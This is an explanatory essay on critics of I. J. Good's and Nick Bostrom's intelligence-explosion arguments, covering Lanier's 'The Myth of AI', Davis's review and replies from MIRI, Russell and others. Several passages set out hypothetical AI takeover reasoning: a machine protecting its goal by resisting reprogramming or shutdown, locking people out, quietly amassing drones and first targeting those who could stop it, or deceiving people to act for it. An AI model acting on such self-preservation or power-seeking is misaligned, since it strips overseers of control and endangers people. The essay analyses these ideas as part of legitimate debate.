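# Critics who rejected general superintelligence and recursive self-improvement

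## What the critics were answering: Good, Bostrom and the intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is a runaway rise in machine intelligence, driven by machines that design better machines. The statistician I. J. Good coined the term in 1965. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) argued that such an explosion was a serious possibility and could produce a machine far more capable than people in almost every field. Between 2014 and 2016, a number of computer scientists, psychologists and writers responded that the ideas behind this argument were mistaken. They did not all reject the same claims, so understanding their objections requires knowing the original argument.

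### Good's argument

Good had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities. So the machine could design better machines than people can, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. The whole thing takes Good a few sentences. With the unstated steps written in, it looks like this:

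1. "Intelligence" names one general capacity, of which a machine can have more or less than a person.
2. People will at some point build a machine that has far more of it than any person.
3. Designing machines takes intelligence, so this machine will design better machines than people can.
4. Designing machines keeps getting easier for better designers, so each machine makes a still better one and the gains do not peter out.
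5. Therefore machine intelligence will leave human intelligence far behind.

Critics attacked premises 1 and 4.

Good never states premise 1. His definition covers all intellectual activities, and a machine could in principle surpass people at each of them through separate, unrelated skills. He assumes a single capacity when he uses the word "better". If the next machine is better at chess but no better at design, the chain stops there. In *The Singularity*, a reconstruction of the argument, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) concedes that it requires there to be such a thing as intelligence, comparable from one system to another, and that someone might deny this. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad likewise insists that anyone who predicts an explosion must first name the quantity that is supposed to grow.

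A narrower argument can do without premise 1. Benthall (2017), arguing against Bostrom in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, observes that an intelligence explosion requires only the abilities used to improve intelligence. A machine that was superb at AI research and poor at everything else could still set off a runaway improvement in AI research. Critics of general intelligence can deny that its successors would also become good at medicine or persuasion, but that doesn't rule out the runaway improvement.

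Premise 4 is easier to test with numbers. If every machine designs a successor 10% more capable than itself, the 25th successor is more than ten times as capable as the first machine. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, every machine is still better than its designer, as Good says, but none is ever more than about 21% more capable than the first. Good's paragraph gives no reason to expect one series rather than the other.

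Recursive self-improvement is the process in which an AI system improves AI systems, including itself, and each improvement helps to make the next. An intelligence explosion is only one possible result. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) deliberately counts as recursive self-improvement even cases where the loop merely speeds up progress by some multiple, or where the gains soon fizzle out.

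### What Bostrom meant by superintelligence

Bostrom defined a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". The chess program Deep Fritz does not qualify, because it is good only at chess. Bostrom admitted the notion was still "quite vague" and split it into three forms.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. Bostrom's example is a computer emulation of a human brain that runs ten thousand times as fast as the original and could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far outstrips anything that exists now. An example would be an Earth with a million times its population and today's means of communication. A quality superintelligence thinks at least as fast as a person and is vastly smarter, in the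 way people are smarter than chimpanzees. Bostrom thought that any of these could eventually build the others, but that a speed superintelligence would be better suited to long chains of steps that must come in order, and a collective one to work that divides into parts.

So it is not quite fair to say that Bostrom simply took intelligence to be a single, undivided thing. But the book does contain a picture that invites the charge. The picture, which comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the future of AI, is a line marked with a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein. Most people would put the two humans far apart, but Yudkowsky puts them very close together, with a long stretch of empty line beyond Einstein. Bostrom uses the picture to warn that progress may look slower than it is, because machines could move slowly past the mouse and the chimpanzee while people still call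 them dumb, then cross the whole human range in about a month.

That would be a striking fact about progress if the distances were right, but the drawing is no evidence that they are. It also works only if mice, people and machines all have a place on the same line. An AI system that is very strong at some things and very weak at others has no obvious place on it.

### The takeoff equation

The core of Bostrom's case about speed is a single equation:

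$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how much of this effort each further improvement takes. Intelligence rises fast if skilled effort is plentiful or the system is easy to improve.

The effort to improve the system comes from the project that builds it, the rest of the world, and the system itself. The system's share is negligible at first, but it grows as the system becomes more capable, and at some point it exceeds the other two combined. Bostrom calls this point the crossover. After it, any gain in the system's ability adds almost directly to the effort that produces the next gain.

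Crossover is more demanding than it may sound. Grace (2014) illustrates this with Google in *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the chapter. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster, and its staff spend half a percent of their working time on searches. The company then saves 0.05% of its work time, and its next improvement arrives about 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback loop is too small to notice. To get near crossover, a firm's product would have to do a large part of the firm's own work.

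Grace also doubted that more effort reliably produces more progress. Public funding for renewable energy rose steeply around 1980, with little visible effect on the performance curves of those technologies. This is only one example, picked for convenience, but it bears on a step in Bostrom's argument that he largely took for granted.

Bostrom gave reasons why recalcitrance might be low once a machine reached human level. Its owners could buy more computers. The machine could read the Library of Congress in a few weeks. Or perhaps only one insight was missing, and finding it would take the machine from below human level to far above it in one jump. A participant in Grace's reading group objected that developers would surely use up the cheap hardware and the ready-made text on the way to human level. The objection has held up at least for text, since developers of language models trained them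 on a large part of the public internet from the start.

### Three cases

Suppose a system is past crossover and gets no outside help. Its intelligence, $I$, starts at 1, and it devotes all of that intelligence to improving itself, so optimization power equals $I$. If $R$ is recalcitrance, then $dI/dt = I/R$, and $R$ alone determines how $I$ grows.

| Recalcitrance | Growth equation | Solution | After 3 time units | Time taken by the first three doublings |
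|---|---|---|---|---|
| $R = 1$ | $dI/dt = I$ | $I = e^t$ | about 20 | 0.69, 0.69, 0.69 |
| $R = 1/I$ | $dI/dt = I^2$ | $I = 1/(1-t)$ | infinite already at time 1 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 |
| $R = I^2$ | $dI/dt = 1/I$ | $I = \sqrt{1+2t}$ | about 2.6 | 1.5, 6, 24 |

With constant recalcitrance, a system twice as intelligent improves twice as fast, and the result is ordinary exponential growth, like compound interest.

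If recalcitrance falls as $1/I$, doubling intelligence doubles the effort and halves the resistance, so the system improves four times as fast. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes half a unit of time, infinitely many doublings fit into a single unit, since $1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + \cdots = 1$.

If recalcitrance rises as $I^2$, doubling intelligence doubles the effort but quadruples the resistance, so the rate of improvement halves. Each doubling takes four times as long as the last. The system keeps getting smarter, but it needs about 200 time units to reach the level that the exponential system reaches in 3.

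Bostrom works through versions of the first two cases only. In the book's version of the explosive case, outside effort continues alongside the machine's own. The system doubles every 18 months before crossover, but the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and the curve goes vertical at month 18. Benthall adds a case in which recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence. The two cancel, so growth is linear and there is no explosion. Benthall is wrong, however, that Bostrom never mentions rising recalcitrance. Bostrom notes that people often make the easiest improvements first and that later ones are harder, but answers that a fast takeoff could still happen if effort grew quickly enough to compensate. The $I^2$ case shows how quickly effort would have to grow.

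Ord writes all of these cases as growth at a rate proportional to some power of the present level. In the table above, the powers are 1, 2 and −1. A power of exactly 1 gives an exponential, anything above 1 gives growth that becomes infinite at a finite time, and anything below 1 gives growth slower than an exponential. This slower growth can still be substantial. If recalcitrance rises only as the square root of $I$, the system stands at 6.25 after 3 time units and at 100 after 18. A critic who shows that self-improvement meets diminishing returns has therefore not shown that it amounts to little. That also depends on how steeply returns decline and whether a time unit is a week or a decade.

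The model has a second gap, which leads back to premise 1. The shape of the curve depends on how one measures $I$. If intelligence grows exponentially but one records its logarithm, as one might well do with test scores, the explosion becomes a straight line, even though the machine and its abilities are the same. Bostrom acknowledged that without some way to quantify intelligence, effort and recalcitrance, the equation is "merely qualitative". Until someone finds a way to quantify them and then learns how recalcitrance behaves, the model is compatible with an explosion, steady growth or a near standstill.

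### What Bostrom did not claim

Some of the replies of 2014 and 2015 were aimed at claims that Bostrom had not made, such as a predicted date for superintelligence. Chalmers reports that Good had expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, but Bostrom wrote that his book did not argue that a big breakthrough was near. The book does report surveys of experts, whose combined median answers gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075, but Bostrom thought these answers put too little weight on later dates. In the interview *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence* (2014), he said "Nobody knows" when asked how long it would be before a machine became superintelligent.

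Bostrom did not claim certainty either. He warns in the preface that many of the book's points are "probably wrong", and he ends the chapter on speed by allowing that a slow takeoff, one lasting decades or centuries, "cannot be excluded". But he thought a takeoff in minutes, days, months or a few years was more likely. Grace set out his argument step by step and did not think it held. Grace found that it relied on assumptions missing from the chapter, including that recalcitrance would not grow much between crossover and superintelligence.

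Bostrom offered the vertical curve as an illustration, not a prediction of infinite intelligence. The assumptions behind it would fail, at the latest, as the system neared the physical limits of information processing. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes growth would become infinite, and gives a reason to expect it to fall below the curve earlier. Growth can only become vertical if the time between one AI system and the successor it builds shrinks towards zero. Once that time can shrink no further, the steepest phase is probably over. But intelligence could still rise enormously before then, so pointing out that nothing grows forever does not answer Bostrom.

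### Why the reaction came in late 2014

*Superintelligence* came out in Britain in July 2014 and in the United States in September, according to Chen (2014), in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*. Its famous readers help explain why a dense book by an Oxford philosopher provoked a public quarrel. Brundage (2015), reviewing the book in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, notes that Bill Gates and Elon Musk both recommended it, and that Musk gave $10 million for AI safety research, $1.5 million of it for a centre led by Bostrom.

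Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, stirred up controversy with remarks about AI in late October, according to CIO's *Stephen Hawking says AI could 'end human race'*. On 2 December the physicist Stephen Hawking, answering a question about the new system he used to communicate, told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race" (*Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*). AFP's *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014) quotes him as saying that such an AI would "re-design itself at an ever increasing rate", which is Good's loop in brief. The first big exchange among the critics came between these two warnings, in mid-November, so only Musk's remarks can have helped to set it off. Hawking's interview then brought the subject to a far larger public while the exchange was still fresh.

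Much of what newspapers printed in reply was weak. Brundage complains of opinion pieces that listed the failings of current AI, as if Bostrom had been describing current AI. More serious critics challenged the reasoning. Some argued that intelligence is not a single quantity that can be increased, which challenges premise 1. Others argued that self-improvement slows because each further unit of effort yields a smaller gain than the last, which challenges premise 4. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, whose talk opened the November exchange, objected to an assumption behind the whole argument. He argued that "AI" as an autonomous being is a myth, and that what goes by that name is the work of people.

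## Jaron Lanier's "The Myth of AI" and the replies of November 2014

Jaron Lanier is a computer scientist and musician who helped to pioneer virtual reality. He also had direct experience of AI, having been chief scientist of the company whose purchase brought Google into face recognition. In November 2014 he visited John Brockman, the editor of Edge.org, a website where scientists and writers discuss one another's ideas. He was thinking about news reports in which Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking described AI as a danger. Hawking had not yet given his BBC interview, but CNBC had run a story about both men's fears in June. Lanier talked for an hour without interruption. Edge published the talk on 14 November, and eighteen people contributed comments. Brockman's introduction mentioned Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as one reason the subject had come back, though Lanier did not name Bostrom in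 his talk.

Lanier had been making this kind of complaint for years. His essay "One Half a Manifesto" (2000) attacked an outlook he called cybernetic totalism, in which people are a kind of computer program and computers will soon surpass them. Edge published a response to that essay too. In 2014 he criticized the same outlook but put more emphasis on who gets paid.

### What Lanier thought was mythical

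Lanier (2014), in *The Myth Of AI*, proposed that the biggest threat from AI probably comes from "AI not actually existing". He argued that "AI" refers to two different things. One is a set of techniques, such as pattern classification, deep learning and theorem proving, which he admired and had worked on. The other is a story in which these techniques add up to a new kind of creature that will surpass people and perhaps rule them. He thought the story was the harmful part, and that using one word for both made it hard to criticise the story without seeming to attack the techniques.

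Lanier also did not say that such a creature was impossible. According to the blog Utopia or Dystopia, which cites a *Vanity Fair* article from the same month, he thought humanlike machines were likely by around 2100. His main argument therefore leaves most of Good's premises unchallenged. It concerns what happens when people believe the story in the meantime.

One result is a cycle of hype and collapse. Researchers promise cars that drive themselves everywhere or programs that hold a full conversation. When these don't arrive, funders withdraw, startups fail and people lose their careers. The field calls these slumps AI winters, and Lanier admitted that his point about them was not new. They are a good reason to promise less, but they are weak evidence of what is possible. Machine translation, for example, lost its American government funding in the mid-1960s, and by 2014 millions of people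 used it.

### Recommendations and the missing baseline

Lanier also thought the story made people too trusting. People like to get along, he argued, so they tend to go along with a program that tells them what they like. His example was Netflix, which had few films to stream in 2014. Its recommendations distracted customers from the small catalogue, and customers thought the program was intelligent because most of its suggestions were fine.

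That is harmless enough with films, but Lanier saw a deeper problem. A recommendation system learns from people's choices while also influencing them. Suppose a shop sells two novels that readers like equally, and 10% of customers would buy each one without a recommendation. Recommending a novel raises that to 20%. If the system starts by recommending the first novel, it records sales of 20% against 10% and keeps recommending the first. The sales figures are accurate, but the gap between them measures the effect of the recommendation rather than any difference in how much readers like the novels.

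To avoid this, he said, a system would need data on people its advice had not influenced. By 2014 such systems were so widespread that he thought no one was left to serve as a baseline. He overlooked a partial remedy, which is for the shop to withhold recommendations from a random sample of customers and compare them with the rest. This would expose the mistake with the novels, but it would help less with customers whose tastes had already been shaped by years of recommendations.

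Lanier described the danger here as "not so much a rise of evil as a rise of nonsense". Superintelligence isn't necessary, because even a mediocre program can cause this danger if enough people trust it.

### The translators

His most important example was machine translation. For about three decades, researchers tried to write a compact program that could take two dictionaries and produce translations. Lanier thought this was reasonable to try, but nobody succeeded. In the 1990s, researchers at IBM and elsewhere instead collected a huge number of human translations and wrote programs that matched phrases in a new document with phrases in that collection. The results were clumsy and sometimes wrong, but usable.

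Technology companies often give such services a name and a face, as with Siri and Cortana, so the user seems to be dealing with one clever machine. But the translation service relies on the work of millions of translators. Because news and slang change daily, the companies collect new examples from them every day, without their knowledge and without paying them.

A common reply is that new technology always puts somebody out of work, and that nobody should have propped up buggy-whip makers once cars arrived. Lanier answered that cars do not need buggy whips, whereas translation programs still need translators. He also rejected the idea that free online services are enough payment. A musician who lives from gig to gig earns nothing when a child falls ill. People invented employment, savings and property to deal with days like that, and free services do not replace them.

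Lanier's argument describes the facts of 2014 well but is weaker on causes. A company that called its product a phrase-matching program would have just as much reason not to pay for the phrases. Perhaps the story of a clever machine makes it easier to forget the translators, but Lanier gave no evidence that they would have earned more without that story. Translators are also "still needed" only as a group. The program would work almost as well without any one of them, so each has very little bargaining power.

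The reliance on translators also matters for the intelligence explosion, though Lanier did not press the point. If a system needs new human work every day, it cannot improve by itself. Its progress depends on how fast people produce examples, and a better program does not make them translate faster. In Bostrom's terms, such a system is far from crossover. But this limit applied to one way of doing translation, and some other AI systems depend much less on human examples. Deep Blue, which Lanier mentioned as another of IBM's invented characters, beat the world chess champion mainly by searching through huge numbers of positions, although grandmasters helped to tune it.

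### Priests, pyramids and premature answers

Lanier thought the people who tell this story had rejected religion and then rebuilt it. In his view, they had replaced the end of days with the singularity, a predicted moment when machines overtake people, and a god whom people should fear with superintelligence. This resemblance to religion is a poor reason to disbelieve Bostrom. Some physicists mistakenly distrusted the Big Bang because it sounded like the Book of Genesis.

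He also used the comparison to make a point about money. Priests have often told people to serve a god when it was the priests who benefited, as when workers build a pyramid for a deity and an elite gets it. In the same way, translators supposedly help "the AI", while most of the money goes to whoever runs the biggest computers. This point holds up better because one can check it against company accounts and translators' incomes, whether or not anybody has religious feelings about computers.

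His complaint about "premature mystery reduction", by which he meant pretending to understand something before one does, comes closer to Good's argument. He said that nobody knew how the brain represents most kinds of thought, and that pointing to the exponential growth of knowledge did not answer this objection. Even if knowledge is growing faster and faster, no one can predict when it will be sufficient without knowing how much is left to learn.

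That objection is sound against anyone who names a date, but it supports a late date no more than an early one. It also assumes that engineers must understand thought before they can build a machine that does what thinking does. Lanier's own example counts against that assumption. Researchers tried for decades to find the compact core of language, and they got usable translation after they stopped looking.

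### The killer drone

Lanier addressed the fear of an AI takeover with a thought experiment in which somebody finds a cheap way to 3D-print a small drone that can fly up to a person and kill them. In one scenario, disaffected teenagers or terrorists print large numbers of these drones and start killing people at random, and nobody can find them all. In the other, an AI program takes over some 3D printers and does the same.

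Lanier thought it made no difference who or what launched the drones. The harm comes from the actuator, the part of a system that acts on the physical world, which here is the drone. The AI would be "only ambiguously there and of little importance". Society has to find a way to stop killer drones from spreading, and he suspected that people in technology talked about AI to avoid this awkward political problem.

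Lanier was right about the drones, because controls on them would help in both scenarios, while a ban on AI would not protect anyone from the teenagers.

The two scenarios come out equal only because Lanier stipulated that the program does the same thing as the teenagers, which keeps its ability to plan from making a difference. The teenagers might quarrel, boast online, forget to charge the batteries and get caught. A much better planner with the same printers might keep quiet until it had enough drones, design them to resist jamming, and first target the people who could shut the printers down. The stronger of two chess players usually wins, even though both start with identical pieces. Lanier half conceded that the program's quality matters when he added that no algorithm was yet "good enough" to run the drones.

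Luke Muehlhauser, then director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studied the risks of superintelligence, gave a short answer along these lines. In a note to MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"*, he wrote that Lanier's claim was like saying that humans rule the planet because of their actuators rather than their intelligence. The comparison oversimplifies a little, since human hands surely helped, but chimpanzees also have hands and humans still decide what happens to them.

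Guarding the actuators is also difficult because one has to know what they are. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, pointed out in his Edge comment that a capable system on the internet would have access to billions of screens and most of our infrastructure. It could get people to act for it by paying or deceiving them, and would not need to start with a drone.

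### How fast AI was improving

Several commenters thought the fear of AI rested on bad extrapolation. The physicist Lee Smolin wrote that the people who worried seemed to offer only a prediction from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Muehlhauser replied that neither MIRI nor Bostrom argued this way. He said that some parts of AI had progressed quickly and others had not, and that most had no good measurements to extrapolate from. Like Bostrom, he expected human-level AI later than the surveyed experts did.

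Kevin Kelly, a technology writer and founding editor of *Wired*, made a better version of the objection. In his comment, which he also posted on his site, The Technium, as *Why I Don't Worry About a Super AI*, he said he had asked AI researchers whether their systems were improving exponentially. They could show exponential growth in inputs such as processors and data, but not in the resulting intelligence, partly because nobody had a way to measure intelligence. Tests did exist for particular skills, such as speech recognition, and on those the systems were approaching zero errors. Kelly concluded that AI was improving steadily but not exponentially, which left decades to prepare.

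The speech recognition example supports his argument less than it seems to. Suppose a program's error rate halves repeatedly, from 20% of words to 10%, 5% and 2.5%. Its accuracy then rises from 80% to 90%, 95% and 97.5%, so progress appears to slow even though the error rate keeps halving. No score with a maximum of 100% can keep growing exponentially, however quickly the program improves.

Kelly's remark about measurement, however, bears directly on Good's first premise, that intelligence is one capacity that a machine can have more of. Muehlhauser largely agreed that good measurements were missing. Kelly concluded from this that people had time, while Muehlhauser concluded that nobody could be confident about when human-level AI would come. Muehlhauser's conclusion follows more naturally, because if nobody can measure intelligence, Kelly cannot know that it is rising steadily.

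The roboticist Rodney Brooks, another commenter, expected a much longer wait. He had given his reasons in *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), which appeared in Robohub three days before Edge published Lanier's talk. He thought the Roomba vacuum cleaner, made by his former company iRobot, perhaps had more volition than any other robot in the world. It finds its way around the furniture and circles over a dirty patch until the patch is clean, but it does not know that houses exist and treats a person in its path like any other obstacle. Brooks argued that an evil machine would need intentions of its own and a deep understanding of people, and that getting there would take thousands of scientists and engineers "most likely, centuries".

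Brooks also cited a study of 95 predictions of human-level AI, in which experts did no better than anyone else. He concluded that everybody was guessing. That conclusion seems to apply to his own estimate of centuries as well.

Some of his reasons are now out of date. He said that deep learning could find the cats in a video but did little to help a machine know that a cat is more like a dog than a salamander, or explain how it knows something. Language models, which are deep-learning systems, can now talk competently about these things. Robots have improved more slowly. A report that Robohub covered in November 2026 still listed embodied AI (AI that acts through a physical body) as an open grand challenge.

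Russell answered Brooks's estimate of centuries with an example from physics, in a comment called "Of Myths and Moonshine". On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed hopes of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. An expert can therefore call something impossible only hours before someone thinks of a way to do it. Russell used the comparison again in slides that MIRI hosts.

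Russell's example is a good warning against relying on an eminent person's dismissal. It is a weaker guide to timing, because he chose one famous case, and experts who correctly called something impossible are rarely remembered. Even in this case, more than five years passed before Szilard's experiment with uranium in March 1939 convinced him that the idea would work. Russell thought that a convincing argument for a more than tiny chance that AI was dangerous was enough to justify taking the danger seriously. He did not claim that the example proved AI dangerous.

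### Whether a machine would want power

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued that people who fear AI imagine intelligent machines as alpha males. In his view, intelligence is the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, but it does not supply the goal, so a brilliant robot need not want to overthrow anyone. He attributed human tyrants' ambitions to natural selection and noted that robots have a different history. A year and a half later, a magazine article reproduced in Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016) quoted this passage.

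Muehlhauser agreed that intelligence and goals are separate, a view Bostrom also holds and calls the orthogonality thesis. But Muehlhauser replied that the worry is that power is useful for almost any goal. A machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi can calculate more of them with more computers, and people might switch it off or want those computers for something else. It therefore has a reason to take control, even without a lust for power.

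Russell made the same argument in terms of optimisation. People give a system an objective that covers only some of the things they care about. Suppose a program divides 100 units of water between a factory and a river, and its sole objective is to raise the factory's output. The best plan sends all 100 units to the factory. This harms the fish in the river because the objective leaves them out, not because the program is hostile to them. A more capable program would find such plans more reliably, and if having more resources or staying switched on would help, it would pursue those too. To do this, the machine only has to make effective decisions and have the means to carry them out. It doesn't have to be conscious, or a creature in Lanier's sense.

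This is a good answer to Pinker's argument about alpha males. But it assumes a system that pursues its objective as far as it can, and engineers may be able to avoid building one. Pinker came closer to making this point in his contribution to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), where he added that slow progress would leave plenty of time for safeguards.

Kelly was also confident about safeguards. As far as he could tell, no AI had yet made a decision that its creators regretted, and if one did, they would change it. Muehlhauser replied with the example of Knight Capital, an American trading firm whose automated trading system malfunctioned in August 2012 and lost about $440 million in under an hour, nearly bankrupting the firm. The example refutes Kelly's claim as he worded it, and it shows that software can do great damage before anybody corrects it. It does not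 show software resisting correction, since Knight's system had an ordinary fault and its staff managed to stop it. The case even lends Lanier some support, because a strict limit on the orders the system could send would have contained the loss regardless of how the software worked internally.

Kelly thought it especially unlikely that an AI would reprogram itself to lock people out. He could not see what it would gain, and thought it might just as well decide to let anybody change it. Muehlhauser answered that a machine with a goal has a reason to protect that goal. A machine meant to compute digits of pi, for example, would compute fewer if people reprogrammed it to do tax returns, so the change would be bad by its current standards. This explains why a machine might try to lock people out, but does not show that it could. Kelly had also said that building a system nobody could hack would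 be an incredible achievement, and Muehlhauser did not respond to this.

Kelly also argued that evolution has made human minds hard to reprogram from within, perhaps because tampering with one's own basic workings is dangerous, and that AI systems might need similar protection. That danger could well discourage a machine from editing its own code while running. But Good's machine designs a separate machine, which it can test before relying on it.

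### The arguments that went unanswered

In a note, Muehlhauser answered Lanier's remark about actuators, but nothing else in the talk. The three misconceptions he discussed came from Smolin, Pinker and Kelly. Russell criticized Brooks and the cruder versions of the fear of AI. Kelly did respond to Lanier's title, writing that people reserve the term "real" AI for whatever machines cannot do yet, so AI will remain a myth even when everyone uses it all day. This is a neat observation about the word, but Lanier was complaining about what companies can do by using it.

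Gizmodo's *The Myth of AI Is More Harmful Than AI Itself* quoted the passage about priests and pyramids at length and objected that there is nothing "fake" about AI as an existential risk. The objection is a fair response to Lanier's more provocative phrases, but it is irrelevant to whether a small elite was getting rich from other people's translations.

Neither Russell nor Muehlhauser addressed the unpaid translators or people's trust in recommendation systems. They could defend Bostrom without doing so, because companies can underpay translators whether or not an intelligence explosion is coming. Lanier thought the issues were connected because fear of an imaginary creature distracted people from present harm. He offered no evidence for this, and many people worry about more than one thing at once.

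MIRI came to share one of Lanier's complaints. Its *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), a reply to Brooks's essay and to the philosopher John Searle, observed that people were increasingly taking sides based on what they associated with the word "AI". MIRI said that people who associated it with science fiction would see AI researchers as mad scientists, while those who spent their days testing image software would see Bostrom as a technophobe. Lanier had wanted separate words for the technology and the myth for much the same reason.

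Utopia or Dystopia was more receptive to Lanier's argument about labour, describing such services as human intelligence that had "suddenly disappeared from the books". Lanier has kept to this argument. In April 2026, Brown University (2026) reported that he granted that AI may well lead to new scientific theories, but insisted that any such theory will rest on the work of real people, whom scientists should keep citing by name.

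## Is intelligence one quantity? Davis's review and the Edge essays of 2014 and 2015

Good's argument requires a machine that is generally smarter than people, and several critics doubted that "generally smarter" has a clear meaning. Suppose a machine scores 90 out of 100 in mathematics and 30 in persuasion, while a person scores 50 and 60. If both abilities count equally, the machine leads by an average of 60 to 55. If persuasion counts three times as much, the person leads by 57.5 to 45. No fact about the machine or the person determines which weighting is right.

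The difficulty disappears if the machine also scores 70 in persuasion, because it is then ahead however the two scores are weighted. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence describes roughly this case, since it covers virtually all domains. So the objection doesn't make superintelligence meaningless. It is a stronger objection to Yudkowsky's line from mouse to Einstein, because the machine that scores 90 and 30 has no clear place on that line.

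### Davis and Bensinger

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, raised the objection in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (Davis 2014), a review of Bostrom's book. He dated it 23 October 2014, three weeks before Edge published Lanier's talk, and the journal *Artificial Intelligence* printed it in 2015. Davis praised the opening chapters as the best survey of their subject he had seen, but complained that Bostrom treated intelligence as a potentially infinite quantity with a "one-dimensional value" and wrote differential equations for it. Davis expected Bostrom to call this a simplification. He answered that the argument depends on it, and that without it there is much less reason to expect a quick passage from human to superhuman intelligence.

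Some things connected with intelligence are quantities, such as processing speed and the size of a brain or a memory. Davis said that nobody knows how they relate to intelligence or has a useful measure for comparing the intelligence of different animals. He also thought these quantities had little to do with differences in intelligence between people, which goes too far. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) reports that people's test scores are robustly associated with simple measures of speed, such as reaction time, and modestly associated with features of the brain.

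Davis accepted that Einstein and the village idiot are close in intelligence compared with a man and a mouse. But he denied that engineers would therefore cross the gap quickly, because Einsteins are rare, and engineers know less about what made Einstein exceptional than about what all people have in common.

Rob Bensinger replied in February 2015, in MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, that Bostrom's actual claims were weaker. Bostrom had offered the equations only as illustrations, and had written in a note that one could instead represent a system's abilities in many dimensions. He had also mocked single scores, writing that if somebody established that an AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do, because it might only have special programs for solving test questions. The two sides barely disagreed about infinity, since Davis had allowed for the finite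 size of the universe in a footnote.

Bensinger was right about what Bostrom believed. But Davis had foreseen that reply, so it doesn't settle whether the argument works without treating intelligence as a single quantity. To address that question, Bensinger turned to a version by Chalmers that never mentions intelligence. In this version, people may build systems that program better than they do, and those systems may build still better programmers. If programming ability correlates with various reasoning abilities, then those abilities will explode as well, unless something prevents it.

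This version is clearer, but it needs the extra premise that better programming brings the other abilities with it. Bensinger acknowledged this. He thought Bostrom's critics should be asking, among other things, whether other abilities would lag far behind the ones that explode.

A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Comments on Ernest Davis's comments on Bostrom's Superintelligence*, conceded that Bostrom's chapter on speed would have been stronger with several dimensions. The contributor still expected a fast takeoff unless all the abilities that matter for self-improvement hit roadblocks. But a single lagging ability could be enough if the research cannot do without it. Suppose AI research requires programming skill, $P$, and skill at choosing experiments, $Q$, and goes only as fast as the weaker of the two allows. Both start at 1, and $Q$ rises by 0.1 per unit of time:

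$$\frac{dP}{dt} = \min(P, Q), \qquad Q = 1 + 0.1t$$

After 10 units of time, $P$ has reached 16. Without the bottleneck, $dP/dt = P$, and $P$ would have reached about 22,000. If better programs also improved $Q$ as fast as they improved $P$, the bottleneck would vanish and the explosion would return. Davis was therefore right that dropping the simplification weakens the argument, but doing so doesn't defeat it.

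Bensinger also defended the use of imprecise terms. He imagined a Sumerian merchant, soon after the invention of writing, who predicts that writing will make society's knowledge grow faster and faster. The merchant would have been right, even though nobody can measure society's knowledge on a single scale. The example is a fair defence of predicting the direction of a change, but the merchant could not have known whether the growth would take decades or millennia, and Bostrom's chapter is about how fast intelligence would grow.

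### Speed, size and power

Bostrom thought that a machine could become superintelligent just by running faster. Davis replied that running faster only saves time. If machine B runs ten times as fast as machine A, then A can do anything B can do, given ten times as long.

Davis was right about what the two machines can eventually do, but in a competition the slower one may not have time to finish. Bensinger imagined a community of AI scientists whose only advantage was thinking a million times as fast as people. They could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour and 2,700 years in a day. He admitted that some steps would not speed up with them, such as building a particle accelerator needed for a discovery.

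Davis also doubted that more intelligence always brings more power. Bostrom had likened the gap between a superintelligence and a person to the gap between a person and a mouse. Davis asked what would follow if it were more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse, since elephants have much bigger brains than mice but do not control the world. Bensinger answered that a millionfold gain in speed is a far larger difference than any between those two animals. It is also a different kind of difference. The elephant example shows that brain size is a poor guide to power, but it leaves open how good a guide intelligence is.

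Davis disagreed with Bostrom mainly about ethics. He argued that a machine good at manipulating people would have to understand their morality, and that getting it to follow that morality would then not be very difficult technically. As a minimum, he suggested telling it to do nothing that a chosen group of admirable dead people would have seriously disapproved of. Bensinger replied that one can understand a stranger's motives without sharing them. He also thought an AI might become good at AI research while it was still blind, and leave computer vision for later. This exchange reversed their earlier positions, since Davis was now assuming that abilities develop together and Bensinger that they can develop separately.

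### Norvig, Poggio and Tooby on many abilities

In January 2015 Edge published answers to its annual question, "What Do You Think About Machines That Think?". The question mentioned Bostrom and quoted Hawking's warning. Nearly 200 people contributed, according to MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*, and they disagreed widely. Joscha Bach expected machines to outperform human minds in every respect, though not instantly, and the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich explained how to prevent an intelligence explosion. But several contributors argued against the idea that intelligence is one thing.

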